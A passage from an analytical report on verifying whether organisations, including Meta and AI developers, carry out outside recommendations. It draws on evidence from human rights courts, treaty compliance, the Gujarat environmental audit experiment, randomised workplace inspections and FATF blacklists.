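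Auditors under the act also have an advantage over the Board because they measure companies against a law. As Shiffman and colleagues point out, the Board both writes its recommendations and judges whether Meta has followed them. An auditor can accept a different solution if it meets the legal obligation. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a client. Many of the act's obligations are also broad, so a company and its auditor can disagree about what compliance requires, much as Meta and the Board disagree about human review.

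### Five ways to stretch a label

Companies sometimes respond to a recommendation by saying they already do what it asks. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook openly review whether its design and policies had contributed to the false story of a stolen election. Meta labelled this "work Meta already does", but the Board found no published information showing this. Meta generally argues that no update is necessary if an existing practice already addresses the recommendation. This is sometimes fair, since outsiders can easily ask for something that already exists inside the company. States can likewise get credit in the Universal Periodic Review for continuing what they were doing. But if the work exists, the company should be able to say when it began and show some evidence of it. Other people can sometimes check the claim. In February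 2026, for example, Meta said it already had a separate queue to help fact-checkers find posts similar to ones they had checked, and the fact-checkers who use the system would know whether it did.

Meta reworded one of the Oversight Board's recommendations when it replied. The Board had asked for a report on how Facebook had enforced all its rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. Meta said it would look for ways to communicate how well it was combating Covid-19 misinformation, a much narrower subject. Shiffman and colleagues put some of the blame on the Board, which had combined several requests, had not said what would count as completion, and had discussed the matter only in writing. The Board now tries to ask for one change at a time, say how it will judge completion, and offer to clarify what it means.

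Clearer wording in a recommendation helps readers notice when a company has done something else instead, but doesn't prevent it. In a later opinion on Covid-19 misinformation, the Oversight Board asked for research on whether Meta's penalties deter repeat offenders, and said it would consider the recommendation implemented when Meta shared the results and published a summary. Meta responded by describing its policy updates and unspecified internal work, and marked the recommendation complete.

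In June 2021, Meta said it was assessing whether it could prioritise appeals from users who claim an exception to its rules, such as satire. It was still assessing this in August 2026. Some delays are reasonable because, as Shiffman and colleagues point out, changes to enforcement often involve several teams and products with their own schedules. That defence is weaker for a recommendation to remove the word "transgenderism" from a written policy, which Meta had been assessing for over a year. Deleting a word is plainly feasible, so Meta may be undecided whether it wants to. A time limit on feasibility studies would force a company to accept or reject the recommendation.

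Meta reported partly carrying out one of the Oversight Board's recommendations without saying which part. In a case about Russian protests, the Board had recommended telling users when a single word or phrase had caused Facebook to remove a post, so that they could repost without it. Meta thought that highlighting particular words could mislead people, so it instead warned users before they published a post that seemed likely to break the rules. Over 12 weeks in 2023, it sent warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content, and users deleted their posts more than 20% of the time.

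This is a respectable alternative, and Meta explained what it had changed and why. But its table gives only the statuses "implementing in part" and "complete", and would look the same if Meta had done only the easiest tenth of the work. OpenAI's label for the recommendation on its "High" capability criteria had the same fault. OpenAI reported the recommendation as implemented, but METR considered it only partially addressed. A company could avoid the problem by giving each part of a recommendation its own status.

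The label also doesn't show whether the change lasted. In a recommendation that Meta answered in February 2026, the Board asked for a similar warning about hateful posts, and for a replacement if the original was "no longer in effect". More than four years after first recommending a notice to users, the Board apparently didn't know whether Meta still used the system it had built in response.

Facebook misplaced an internal rule that allowed people to discuss the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of a Kurdish militant group. The Oversight Board told the company to restore the rule and train its moderators on it. Meta says it did so in full, but the Board's tracker lists the claim as unproven because the guidance and training are internal.

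Some recommendations are easier to check than others. Anyone can read a new sentence in Meta's public rules, and just over half of the recommendations the Board had confirmed by December 2023 concerned those rules. Changes to enforcement made up 29% of the confirmed recommendations but 47% of those in progress. A company could therefore improve its verified rate by concentrating on rewriting its policies, even if changes to its software would help users more.

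Meta's reasons for withholding data include privacy, security, the cost of collecting it and the fact that it may no longer exist. Meta improved its detection of breast cancer posts in July 2021, but an earlier Oversight Board tracker listed the improvement as unproven. Meta eventually reported that, in 30 days in 2023, the change had sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that would otherwise have been removed automatically, and a second new system had sent another 1,000. Meta couldn't give a total for the two years since the change because of its rules on deleting data. It also didn't say how many breast cancer posts it was still removing, so the 2,500 could be most of the wrongly flagged posts or a small fraction of them.

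Some of these obstacles would disappear if the company and the checker agreed on the evidence before the work began. Meta could then have kept a monthly count from July 2021 without keeping anyone's posts. Confidential evidence needs a different solution, such as letting a checker see it but publish only a verdict. Similarly, the Digital Services Act lets platforms remove confidential information from the published audit documents but requires them to send regulators the full versions.

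## Why recipients carry out only part of what is asked

Meta carried out many of the Oversight Board's recommendations only in part. It may have deliberately avoided the burdensome parts, lacked the staff or time to finish, or thought the Board was wrong, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Political scientists have met the same problem when studying states that lose cases before international human rights courts. Unlike most recommendations, these courts' judgments are legally binding, but the courts can't enforce them. Since one judgment often requires several different actions, researchers can see which ones states leave undone.

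### Partial compliance with two courts

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights orders specific measures, such as paying victims, apologising, prosecuting the people responsible or changing a law, and monitors compliance itself. The European Court of Human Rights usually identifies the violation and lets the state choose the remedy, which the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, then supervises. *A comparison of the European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights* (Hawkins and Jacoby, 2010) found partial compliance in both systems. States had partly complied in 83% of the 81 Inter-American cases with compliance reports, fully complied in 6% and done nothing in 11%. European states complied fully with most judgments, but 85 of the 90 pending cases that Hawkins and Jacoby examined from four countries showed partial compliance.

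Hawkins and Jacoby argue that states often stop at partial compliance rather than going on to comply fully. The 83% figure is weak evidence of this because it counts whole cases, and the average Inter-American case has 7.5 measures (Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and colleagues, 2019, *Compliance with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*). If a state tossed a coin to decide whether to carry out each of seven measures, it would on average carry out all seven in one case out of 128 and none in one case out of 128. More than 98% of its cases would show partial compliance, even though the state had no strategy of complying partially.

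A count on a single date also makes slow states look like unwilling ones. By the end of 2010, states had fully carried out 30% of the measures that the Inter-American Court had ordered since 1989. Excluding measures from the last three years, the figure was 41%. Pérez-Liñán and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that a state completes a measure in any given year. Suppose one state took seven years over one measure and eight over another, an average of one completion every 7.5 years. Another state was ordered to carry out two measures in 2009 and had completed one by the end of 2010. Counting both calendar years for each measure, that is one completion in four years. A simple count gives the slower state 100% and the faster one 50%.

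States carry out some kinds of measures far more often than others. In Hawkins and Jacoby's sample of 703 measures, states had complied with 40 to 43% of those requiring apologies or material reparations, but only 7 to 19% of those requiring new laws or investigations. In *The Price of Justice*, Haglund and Parente (2025) quote later figures from Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and Morrison of 64% for compensation and 11% for prosecutions.

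### Choosing the cheap parts

Hillebrecht (2014), in *Domestic Politics and International Human Rights Tribunals*, uses the term "à la carte compliance" for governments choosing which of a court's demands to carry out. A government can pay the victims and apologise without changing its police or army. Hillebrecht's research summary, *Compliance with Human Rights Tribunals* (2013), gives Colombia as an example of a government that sometimes complied to signal its commitment to human rights, and notes that carrying out part of a ruling can send this signal.

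But the same pattern could arise without that calculation. A single government office can often pay compensation, while a prosecution needs independent judges and a new law needs a parliament. Hillebrecht also makes this point, and finds that compliance works best when all three branches of government cooperate. AI companies divide authority in a similar way. A safety team may be able to rewrite a test by itself, but it probably can't delay a launch.

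Haglund and Parente partly avoid this problem by comparing payments only with other payments. States took from two months to 21 years to pay. They took longer when awards were larger or there were more victims, as we would expect if they were short of money or administrators. But Haglund and Parente also predicted, and found, that states paid sympathetic victims, such as women and children, sooner than convicted or alleged criminals. It costs no more to pay a prisoner than a child, so a lack of money can't explain that difference.

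### Doing the minimum

States can also respond to every part of a judgment but do as little as possible about each. In *Strategies of Compliance with the European Court of Human Rights* (2018), von Staden studied Germany and the UK. Both countries generally complied in the end, but tended to choose remedies that limited the political or material burden, or that left them some control. Von Staden calls this "minimalist compliance".

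The UK's response to rulings on prisoners' voting rights is an extreme case. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK's ban on convicted prisoners voting, because the ban took no account of their offences or the length of their sentences. In 2010 it said explicitly that the UK had to amend the law. Parliament opposed this, so the government looked for changes it could make without legislation. In 2018 the government reported that prisoners could vote while on temporary release or home curfew, and that courts would tell people being sent to prison that they were losing the vote.

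In 2017, the UK proposed a plan on prisoner voting, which the Committee of Ministers noted "with satisfaction." Yet only about 100 people stood to benefit, according to a newspaper estimate that von Staden (2018) quotes in *Pushing the Envelope*. Most of the people who had won their cases would still have been unable to vote, because they were in prison on election day.

Von Staden suggests that the committee may have wanted to end a long dispute, since other states were using the UK's inaction to excuse their own. It may also have thought that the court had gone too far. In either case, the committee checked compliance and so set the minimum the UK had to do, and it accepted less than the court had asked for. The UK had also announced its plan before carrying it out, to find out whether the committee would accept it. An honest recipient might do the same to avoid wasted work, but asking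 in advance also lets a reluctant one find out the least it has to do.

### Formal structures and daily work

Sometimes a recipient sets up the committee or policy that outsiders wanted, but its staff go on working as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why this arrangement can last. Organisations need outsiders to see them as legitimate, so they adopt the departments, professions and procedures that society expects. These often conflict with efficient work or with one another. Organisations can avoid the conflict by "decoupling" their formal structure from their daily activity, so that each can change without much affecting the other.

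FATF's finding that countries' laws were much better than their results fits this theory well. The theory also predicts that such organisations will try to minimise inspection, since an inspector might discover the gap. A developer of this kind would more readily accept a recommendation to create a safety committee than one to let outsiders read the committee's minutes.

Decoupling can happen in good faith. Meyer and Rowan describe staff who sincerely support the official structure but solve practical problems informally, and they think this may be the most reasonable way to get good work out of people when the formal rules are inconsistent. They also expect less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they have a harder time telling whether a school has taught its pupils well. AI developers probably fall in between, because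 outsiders can test a released model but can't see how the company decided to release it.

Meyer and Rowan's paper is mainly theoretical, with examples from schools, hospitals and businesses, so it doesn't show how common decoupling is. It does give a reason to look at decisions when checking whether governance recommendations were carried out. If a safety committee has existed for two years and has never delayed or changed anything, it may be decoupled from the company's decisions, or the company may have brought it only safe proposals.

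### Easy demands

A high implementation rate can also result from easy recommendations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, make a similar point about treaties. States choose which treaties to sign, so good compliance may only show that they avoid difficult ones. The paper compares this to school orchestras that make few mistakes although they rehearse much less than before. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, so their few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are unnecessary.

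Downs and colleagues measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to lower them. Each can gain by secretly keeping its tariff high, and the other can punish it by raising tariffs again for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37%.

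The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the logic applies to recommendations too. If nobody punishes a refusal, we should expect recipients to carry out mostly what they were nearly willing to do. Governments readily accept soft recommendations in the Universal Periodic Review, which is consistent with this.

Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the recipient would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from a state's position when it signed the treaty, or from the trend before that. A checker could record a developer's existing plans before making recommendations. Without such a record, a developer can get full credit for work it had already scheduled.

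### The case for good faith

Downs and colleagues were replying to the more optimistic view of Chayes and Chayes (1993), who argue in *On compliance* that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They attribute most shortfalls to ambiguous texts, limited capacity and the time that large changes take. For instance, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricted. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't report fully without technical help, so punishing them would not have produced the data.

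More detailed wording doesn't always resolve ambiguity. Chayes and Chayes point out that precise rules create loopholes, as in tax law, and that a general standard can work better if people trust those who apply it. This is a reasonable objection to the common advice to make recommendations as specific as possible, since a developer told to block ten named attacks can do so and ignore any others.

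Chayes and Chayes also describe how a recipient can conscientiously follow its own interpretation of a rule and still leave others unable to check that it has. The Reagan administration wanted to test missile defences while staying within a treaty that restricted them. A special legal unit reviewed each test under detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes believe the unit applied these rules carefully, but the rules were secret, and outsiders could not see some of the limits on the equipment. They doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Outsiders may find it just as hard to check an AI company's private assurance that it has met a recommendation, even if the assurance is sincere.

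Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but give examples of deliberate violations. A naval treaty of the 1920s let countries convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American carriers came to nearly 36,000. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation for exceeding a size limit. Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate, citing a Soviet radar station built hundreds of kilometres from where a treaty allowed it.

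Some failures don't fit either view well. Norway fell far short of its 2010 target for nitrogen oxide emissions, and Tveit (2018), in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*, found little evidence that ambiguity, incapacity or lack of time was responsible. But Norway introduced a tax on the emissions in 2007, which a state that simply intended to ignore its promise would be unlikely to do. The tax came too late to meet the target. People within a government or company want different things, and those who want to comply may get their way only after the deadline.

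### Evidence about motives

If a recipient has done the cheap parts of a set of recommendations and left the expensive ones, we can't conclude that it was acting strategically. A recipient with too little money would do the same. Other evidence is more useful:

| Evidence | Strategy | Incapacity | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap parts left undone | Those that would expose or restrict the recipient | Few | Those it objected to from the start |
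| More money, staff or time | Little change | More work gets done | Little change |
| Closer scrutiny | More work gets done | Little change | The recipient defends its position |
| Reasons for the shortfall | Appear late, or change when someone answers them | Name a shortage that records can confirm | Stay the same, and match the recipient's conduct elsewhere |

The Inter-American Court sometimes holds hearings to question states about unfinished measures. *Effect of Supervision Hearings on Compliance with Reparation Measures* (Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa, 2020) found that these hearings made full compliance more likely but had no visible effect on partial compliance. A hearing doesn't give a state any money, so states that finished the work because of one probably had the means already. This suggests they had left it unfinished because they were unwilling or inattentive, although a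 hearing can also clarify what the court wants.

OpenAI did not give METR clear criteria for "High" capability, and inability is an unlikely explanation. By its own account, OpenAI already had internal thresholds, and publishing them would have taken little work. Its preference for "a holistic process" might be a real objection to relying on fixed thresholds, but it could still have published them and said that it also considers other evidence. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI had a good reason for secrecy or wanted to keep its freedom to decide.

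A checker should decide whether the work is done before asking why it isn't, because a sympathetic reason doesn't make an unfinished safeguard safer. The reason then affects what to do next. More time or technical help is useful to a recipient that can't finish the work, but publicity or a penalty may be needed if it refuses. If the recipient honestly disagrees, the reviewer should consider whether the recommendation was right.

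### Scores by count and by weight

Suppose a reviewer makes ten recommendations to an AI developer. Seven are small, and each takes one unit of effort and removes one unit of risk. The other three are large, and each takes ten units of effort and removes ten units of risk. Together, the ten recommendations would remove 37 units of risk.

| What the developer does | Cost | Score by count | Score by weight |
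|---|---|---|---|
| The seven small ones | 7 | 70% | 19% |
| One large one | 10 | 10% | 27% |
| The seven small ones and one large one | 17 | 80% | 46% |
| Two large ones | 20 | 20% | 54% |
| All ten | 37 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a developer receives ten recommendations, of which seven are small and would each remove 1 unit of risk, and three are large and would each remove 10. If it carries out only the seven small ones, it can report 70% completion but removes only 7 of the 37 units of risk. Now suppose each recommendation takes effort in proportion to the risk it removes, and the developer has 20 units of effort available. Carrying out two large recommendations would remove 20 units of risk but score only 20%, while carrying out the seven small ones and one large one would remove 17 units and score 80%. A developer judged by the count therefore has a reason to choose the less safe option.

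The 19% doesn't prove bad faith, however. In this example, each unit of effort removes the same amount of risk, so a developer that really had only seven units available would have done as well as it could. The same choice would be harder for a large company to justify.

The weights are open to dispute because nobody can measure these risks precisely. The developer might say that each large recommendation is worth only three small ones, which would raise its score to 44%. A critic might say 30, which would lower it to 7%. If each large recommendation has a weight of *w*, the score is 7 ÷ (7 + 3*w*), which is below 50% whenever *w* is more than about 2.3. The two sides can therefore agree that the developer has dealt with less than half of the risk without agreeing on the exact weight.

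Adding up the weights also assumes that each recommendation reduces risk independently. Two filters that block the same attack are worth less than their combined weights, and a monitoring system may be worthless unless someone has the authority to act on its alerts. A few broad levels of importance, like METR's "urgent" label, are probably better than invented precise numbers. The reviewer should set the levels before the developer replies, because afterwards each side knows which weights would help it. Publishing the status of every recommendation lets readers try their own weights.

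Even a good set of weights covers only the recommendations that the reviewer makes. If the developer can exclude the three large ones from the review, it can carry out the remaining seven and score 100% by count and by weight, even though it has done the same work as before and the calculation now leaves out 30 units of risk. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days for changes to its gpt-oss experiments could have had this effect.

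Reviewers could reduce this problem by publishing the limits on their work and listing the important questions they were not allowed to examine. In the example, readers would see from the list that the 100% covered only seven of the ten subjects the reviewer thought important. The developer would have to permit this, so the reviewer should ask for permission before signing the contract.

### When a refusal is justified

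Developers sometimes have good reason to refuse a recommendation. Outside reviewers often know less about a system than the people who built it, and may recommend a safeguard that blocks legitimate medical questions or creates a new weakness. A recommendation about one model may be pointless by the time its successor is in use. Two reviewers can also recommend incompatible things, such as keeping more user data to detect misuse and deleting it sooner to protect privacy. If a developer accepts every recommendation, it may be following bad advice, or its reviewers may be asking for too little.

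Chayes and Chayes treat ambiguity, incapacity and lack of time as "defenses" that a state acting in good faith can offer when accused of breaking a treaty. The same approach suits recommendations. The recipient should have to justify not carrying out a recommendation, and someone else should decide whether the justification is good enough. Unlike a general statement such as "We take a holistic approach to safety", a convincing refusal would come before the deadline, address the specific recommendation, include evidence and say what the recipient will do about the underlying risk.

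Hawkins and Jacoby use "state substitution" for cases in which a state responds to a judgment differently from how the court ordered. A checker can accept an alternative that meets the objective, as the NTSB does. But an alternative can be much weaker than the original recommendation, so the checker needs to compare their effects on the risk. For instance, if a reviewer recommends delaying a launch until a filter works, releasing the model to a small group of vetted users might be a good substitute, but adding a warning label probably wouldn't be.

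A checker also has to decide how refusals affect the score. Suppose the developer in the example convinces the reviewer that one of the large recommendations was a mistake, and the reviewer withdraws it. Nine recommendations remain, and the developer's score for carrying out the seven small ones rises to 78% by count and 26% by weight. That is fair, because the developer shouldn't lose points for rejecting a mistaken recommendation. But if the developer could remove recommendations without the reviewer's agreement, it could refuse all three large ones and give itself 100%. Refusals that remain in dispute should stay in the total and be labeled separately, so that readers can see how much they affect the score.

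The prisoners' voting case shows why it is useful to distinguish refusal from minimal compliance. The UK had a serious argument that an elected parliament, not an international court, should decide who can vote. It could have kept defending that position openly, though this would have left it in breach of a binding judgment. Instead, it made small changes and told the Committee of Ministers that the cases "can now be closed". An AI developer that disagrees with a recommendation usually has no such legal duty, so it can refuse and give its reasons without having to describe a minor change as compliance.

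## Experiments and statistical studies of what raises implementation

Recipients that get closer checking usually differ from those that don't. A nuclear plant that invites the IAEA back probably has progress to show, while GAO writes letters about recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out. If the plant does well and the agency badly, we can't tell how much the checking contributed. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets checked, as they did with pollution auditors in India. Another team used workplace inspections that California had already assigned at random. Treaties and blacklists aren't assigned at random, so studies of states have to rely on weaker statistical comparisons.

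Most of these studies measure whether organisations follow standing rules, such as pollution limits, rather than whether they carry out specific recommendations. But they test tools that a reviewer of AI developers might also use, including independent payment, surprise visits and public lists.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audited

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, much as large platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, recommended improvements, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. To guard against collusion, the rules let an audit firm work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence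 for filing inaccurate reports.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

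The researchers and the regulator randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years. The other 240 stayed under the old rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund raised for the study |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
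| Back-checks | None until a final comparison | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the back-checks |

A back-check is a second, independent check of a sample of results. The colleges usually did theirs within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

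Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% were above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has a reason to choose one that passes but isn't suspiciously low.

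The results for all pollutants together show how much the new rules changed the auditors' reports:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If all the errors favoured the plants, the back-checks would have confirmed about 66% of the "compliant" readings under the old rules and 92% under the new ones. These percentages don't measure how clean the plants were.

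Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 firms in the second year. They reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, where the plant could no longer choose its auditor and someone might check the auditor's work, than at the other plants. So the new rules changed how the same firms reported, not only which auditors took part.

### Cleaner plants that still broke the rules

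The researchers also measured the plants' pollution about six months after the last audits. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts, and many presumably remained above the limit. A plant that cuts its pollution from five times the limit to three times does a lot for the people living nearby but still counts as non-compliant. The dirtiest plants had good reason to act because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

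The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in honesty because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since the plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also dirty.

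The regulator's powers probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten plants in the sample. An honest report could therefore be very expensive for the plant. An AI developer that receives an honest but critical review usually faces no comparable penalty, so we can't assume that better reviews alone would have a similar effect on its behaviour. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

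### Four changes at once

The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package made auditors more honest, but it can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the same package. Several explanations fit the main results. Auditors may have told the truth because the plant couldn't dismiss them, because they feared the back-checks, or because they wanted the bonus. The higher fee may have let them do the measurements, or made them more afraid of losing the work.

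Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test the four parts separately. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30. They also expected some parts to fail without the others. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would attract more customers, even if someone occasionally repeated its measurements. Paying auditors from a central fund has a similar weakness if plants can choose which auditor the fund pays.

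Auditors under the new rules already reported higher pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the bonus can't explain the whole effect. When the bonus began, their reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonus also had an effect, but it started everywhere on the same date, and something else could have changed for these auditors at that time.

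Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Auditors who had just experienced one at a plant under the old rules then reported more accurately at such plants, possibly because they realised that the colleges could check those plants too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

It would be risky for a reviewer of AI developers to copy only the Gujarat experiment's payment arrangement. A developer could agree to pay its evaluators through an independent fund while still choosing them and controlling what they see. The experiment doesn't show that this would make their reports more honest. It also doesn't show how to finance such a fund permanently, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

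### Inspections by lottery

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because of a complaint or an accident, which makes ordinary comparisons misleading. The inspected workplaces may be more dangerous than the rest, which would make inspections look useless. Or an unusually bad year may have prompted the inspection. Injuries would then probably have fallen the next year anyway, making the inspection look more effective than it was.

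In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided these problems by studying random inspections in California. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

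If injuries fell by 9% and their total cost by 26%, the average cost per injury fell by about 19%. Inspections may therefore have been especially effective against serious injuries, though a few very expensive claims can change the total a lot.

Injuries are a better measure than the number of hazards an employer says it has removed, because they are the harm that inspections are meant to prevent. But injury counts still depend on reporting, and an employer that feared another visit might discourage workers from making claims, which would exaggerate the benefit of inspections. Serious injuries, such as broken legs, cost more and are harder to hide than bruises, so the fall in costs makes it less likely that concealment explains the whole result.

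Because the inspections were assigned by lottery, they fairly clearly caused the improvement. But an inspector looks around, may order changes and can impose penalties, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the visit from the effect of fearing a fine. It also doesn't test whether a second visit adds anything to the first. A reviewer with no power to punish an AI developer might achieve less by visiting.

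### When companies keep their promises

AI developers often promise to regulate themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined similar promises by American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when a promise improved compliance and when it was only symbolic.

Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's magazine article about the research, reports that surveillance by regulators did more than threats to make companies follow through. It adds that penalties can also improve compliance, and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs".

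A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that abnormal events causing toxic pollution became less common at plants that had committed to police themselves. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these plants. But the evidence for both effects was confined to plants with clean records, so regulators seem to have reduced scrutiny at roughly the right plants.

Plants chose whether to promise to police themselves, rather than being assigned at random. A plant that had just hired a good environmental manager might make the promise and also pollute less, even if the promise itself changed nothing. Researchers can compare plants with similar histories, but they can't easily observe what the managers already intended to do.

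This is a serious problem for anyone studying whether asking for promises reduces pollution, but it matters less to a checker deciding whom to trust. If plants with clean records usually keep their promises, the checker can use that pattern without knowing why it exists. The same approach might work for AI developers, although their records are short and often consist of their own claims. A developer that has repeatedly proved it made the changes it reported would need fewer checks than one whose earlier claims failed verification.

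### Reports and visits against torture

Some of the best-known statistical work on reporting by states concerns torture. In *The Proof Is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) describe recent research that found reporting to human rights bodies was associated with better practices. Earlier scholars had often dismissed such reports as inconsequential. Creamer and Simmons document four ways reporting can help: officials may come to accept human rights norms, governments may learn how to apply them, campaigners may organise around the process, and reporting may help develop the law.

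Creamer and Simmons tested the effect more directly in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, using data on states' reports to the Committee against Torture. They concluded that the reporting process affected how widespread torture and inhumane treatment were. They argue that it gives people inside a country information they can use to press the government, which fits Krommendijk's finding about the role of campaigners and members of parliament.

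But governments choose whether to join a treaty and, in practice, whether to send their reports on time. A government that is already reforming its police has good news to report, so reporting and better treatment of prisoners would go together even if nobody read the reports. Statistical controls for wealth or democracy can't fully remove this problem, because two equally rich democracies may have very different plans for their police.

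Torture is also difficult to measure because the people responsible try to hide it. If reporting makes a country more open, outsiders may discover more abuse even while the true amount is falling, and the study would underestimate the benefit. Self-selection tends to exaggerate the benefit, so the real effect could be larger or smaller than estimated. The research also concerns the reporting process as a whole, so it doesn't show whether grading states adds anything.

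Visitors may learn things that a government leaves out of its report. Carver and Handley's 2016 book on torture prevention covers 16 countries from 1985 to 2014. Torture declined in all 16, according to *Does torture prevention work?*, a summary by the Association for the Prevention of Torture, which commissioned the research. The most effective measures were practical safeguards from the first moments of detention, such as giving detainees access to a lawyer and telling their families. The summary also recommends openness in places of detention, including through unannounced visits.

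Carver and Handley scored 66 measures for preventing torture and compared them with a score for its frequency, severity and geographical spread. They explain in International Law Observer that they grouped the measures into detention safeguards, prosecutions, monitoring and complaints, and scored law and practice separately. Like FATF, they found a large gap between law and practice. For example, a law giving prisoners a lawyer did little if the police didn't let the lawyer in.

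The evidence on unannounced visits is weaker than the evidence on detention practice in general. The researchers could test each of the 66 measures separately, but they had to use combined scores to account for several factors at once. Countries that allow surprise visits may also let prisoners call lawyers, and in a test of visits alone, the lawyers' effect would then appear to come from the visits. Even if none of the 66 measures had any effect, about three would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

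The shared decline in torture makes the problem worse, because any safeguard that became more common over those 30 years would tend to be associated with less torture, whether or not it helped. A government that allows unannounced inspections has also probably already decided to prevent torture.

APT nevertheless writes that monitoring bodies have "a clear effect on reducing torture". It acknowledges that the research did not set out to evaluate the national monitoring bodies required by the UN's torture protocol, and that only two of the 16 countries had one operating during part of the period. The statistics are consistent with APT's view, but the California lottery is much stronger evidence that visits work.

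### Blacklists and the fear of losing money

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that the Financial Action Task Force's public list of poor performers works because banks treat listed countries as riskier. The banks move money elsewhere or make transactions more expensive, and governments pass laws to get off the list.

The main outcome was whether a country had made financing terrorism a crime. In a talk about a later book on the subject, Morse reported that almost all listed countries had adopted a strong law after 60 months, compared with about 25% of unlisted ones. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. These figures are compatible if "eight times" refers to the chance of adopting the law in any given month, because eight times the monthly rate would raise the 25% to roughly 90% (1 −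 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90).

Self-selection is a less obvious explanation here than in the torture studies, because the listed countries started out behind. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF would later list had a strong law, while about 20% of the never-listed countries did. The listed countries then overtook Germany and Brazil, among others. It would be surprising if they had all become more interested in the subject for reasons unrelated to the listing.

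Still, FATF listed countries because of their poor results, not at random. It also told them what to fix and kept monitoring them, so the comparison tests listing combined with specific demands and repeated follow-up. It may understate the effect of the threat of listing, because some countries reformed quickly enough to stay off the list and are counted as unlisted.

A new law is also a limited measure of success. FATF rated countries' laws satisfactory far more often than their results. Morse noted that terrorist attacks tended to become less frequent and less deadly after countries adopted comprehensive laws, but said this correlation couldn't establish cause. A government worried about terrorism may pass a law and strengthen its police at the same time.

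Researchers disagree about whether listing really costs countries money. Morse estimated that it reduced lending by international banks by about 14%. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, reexamined this claim. A later version of their analysis shows how much the result depends on which countries are included:

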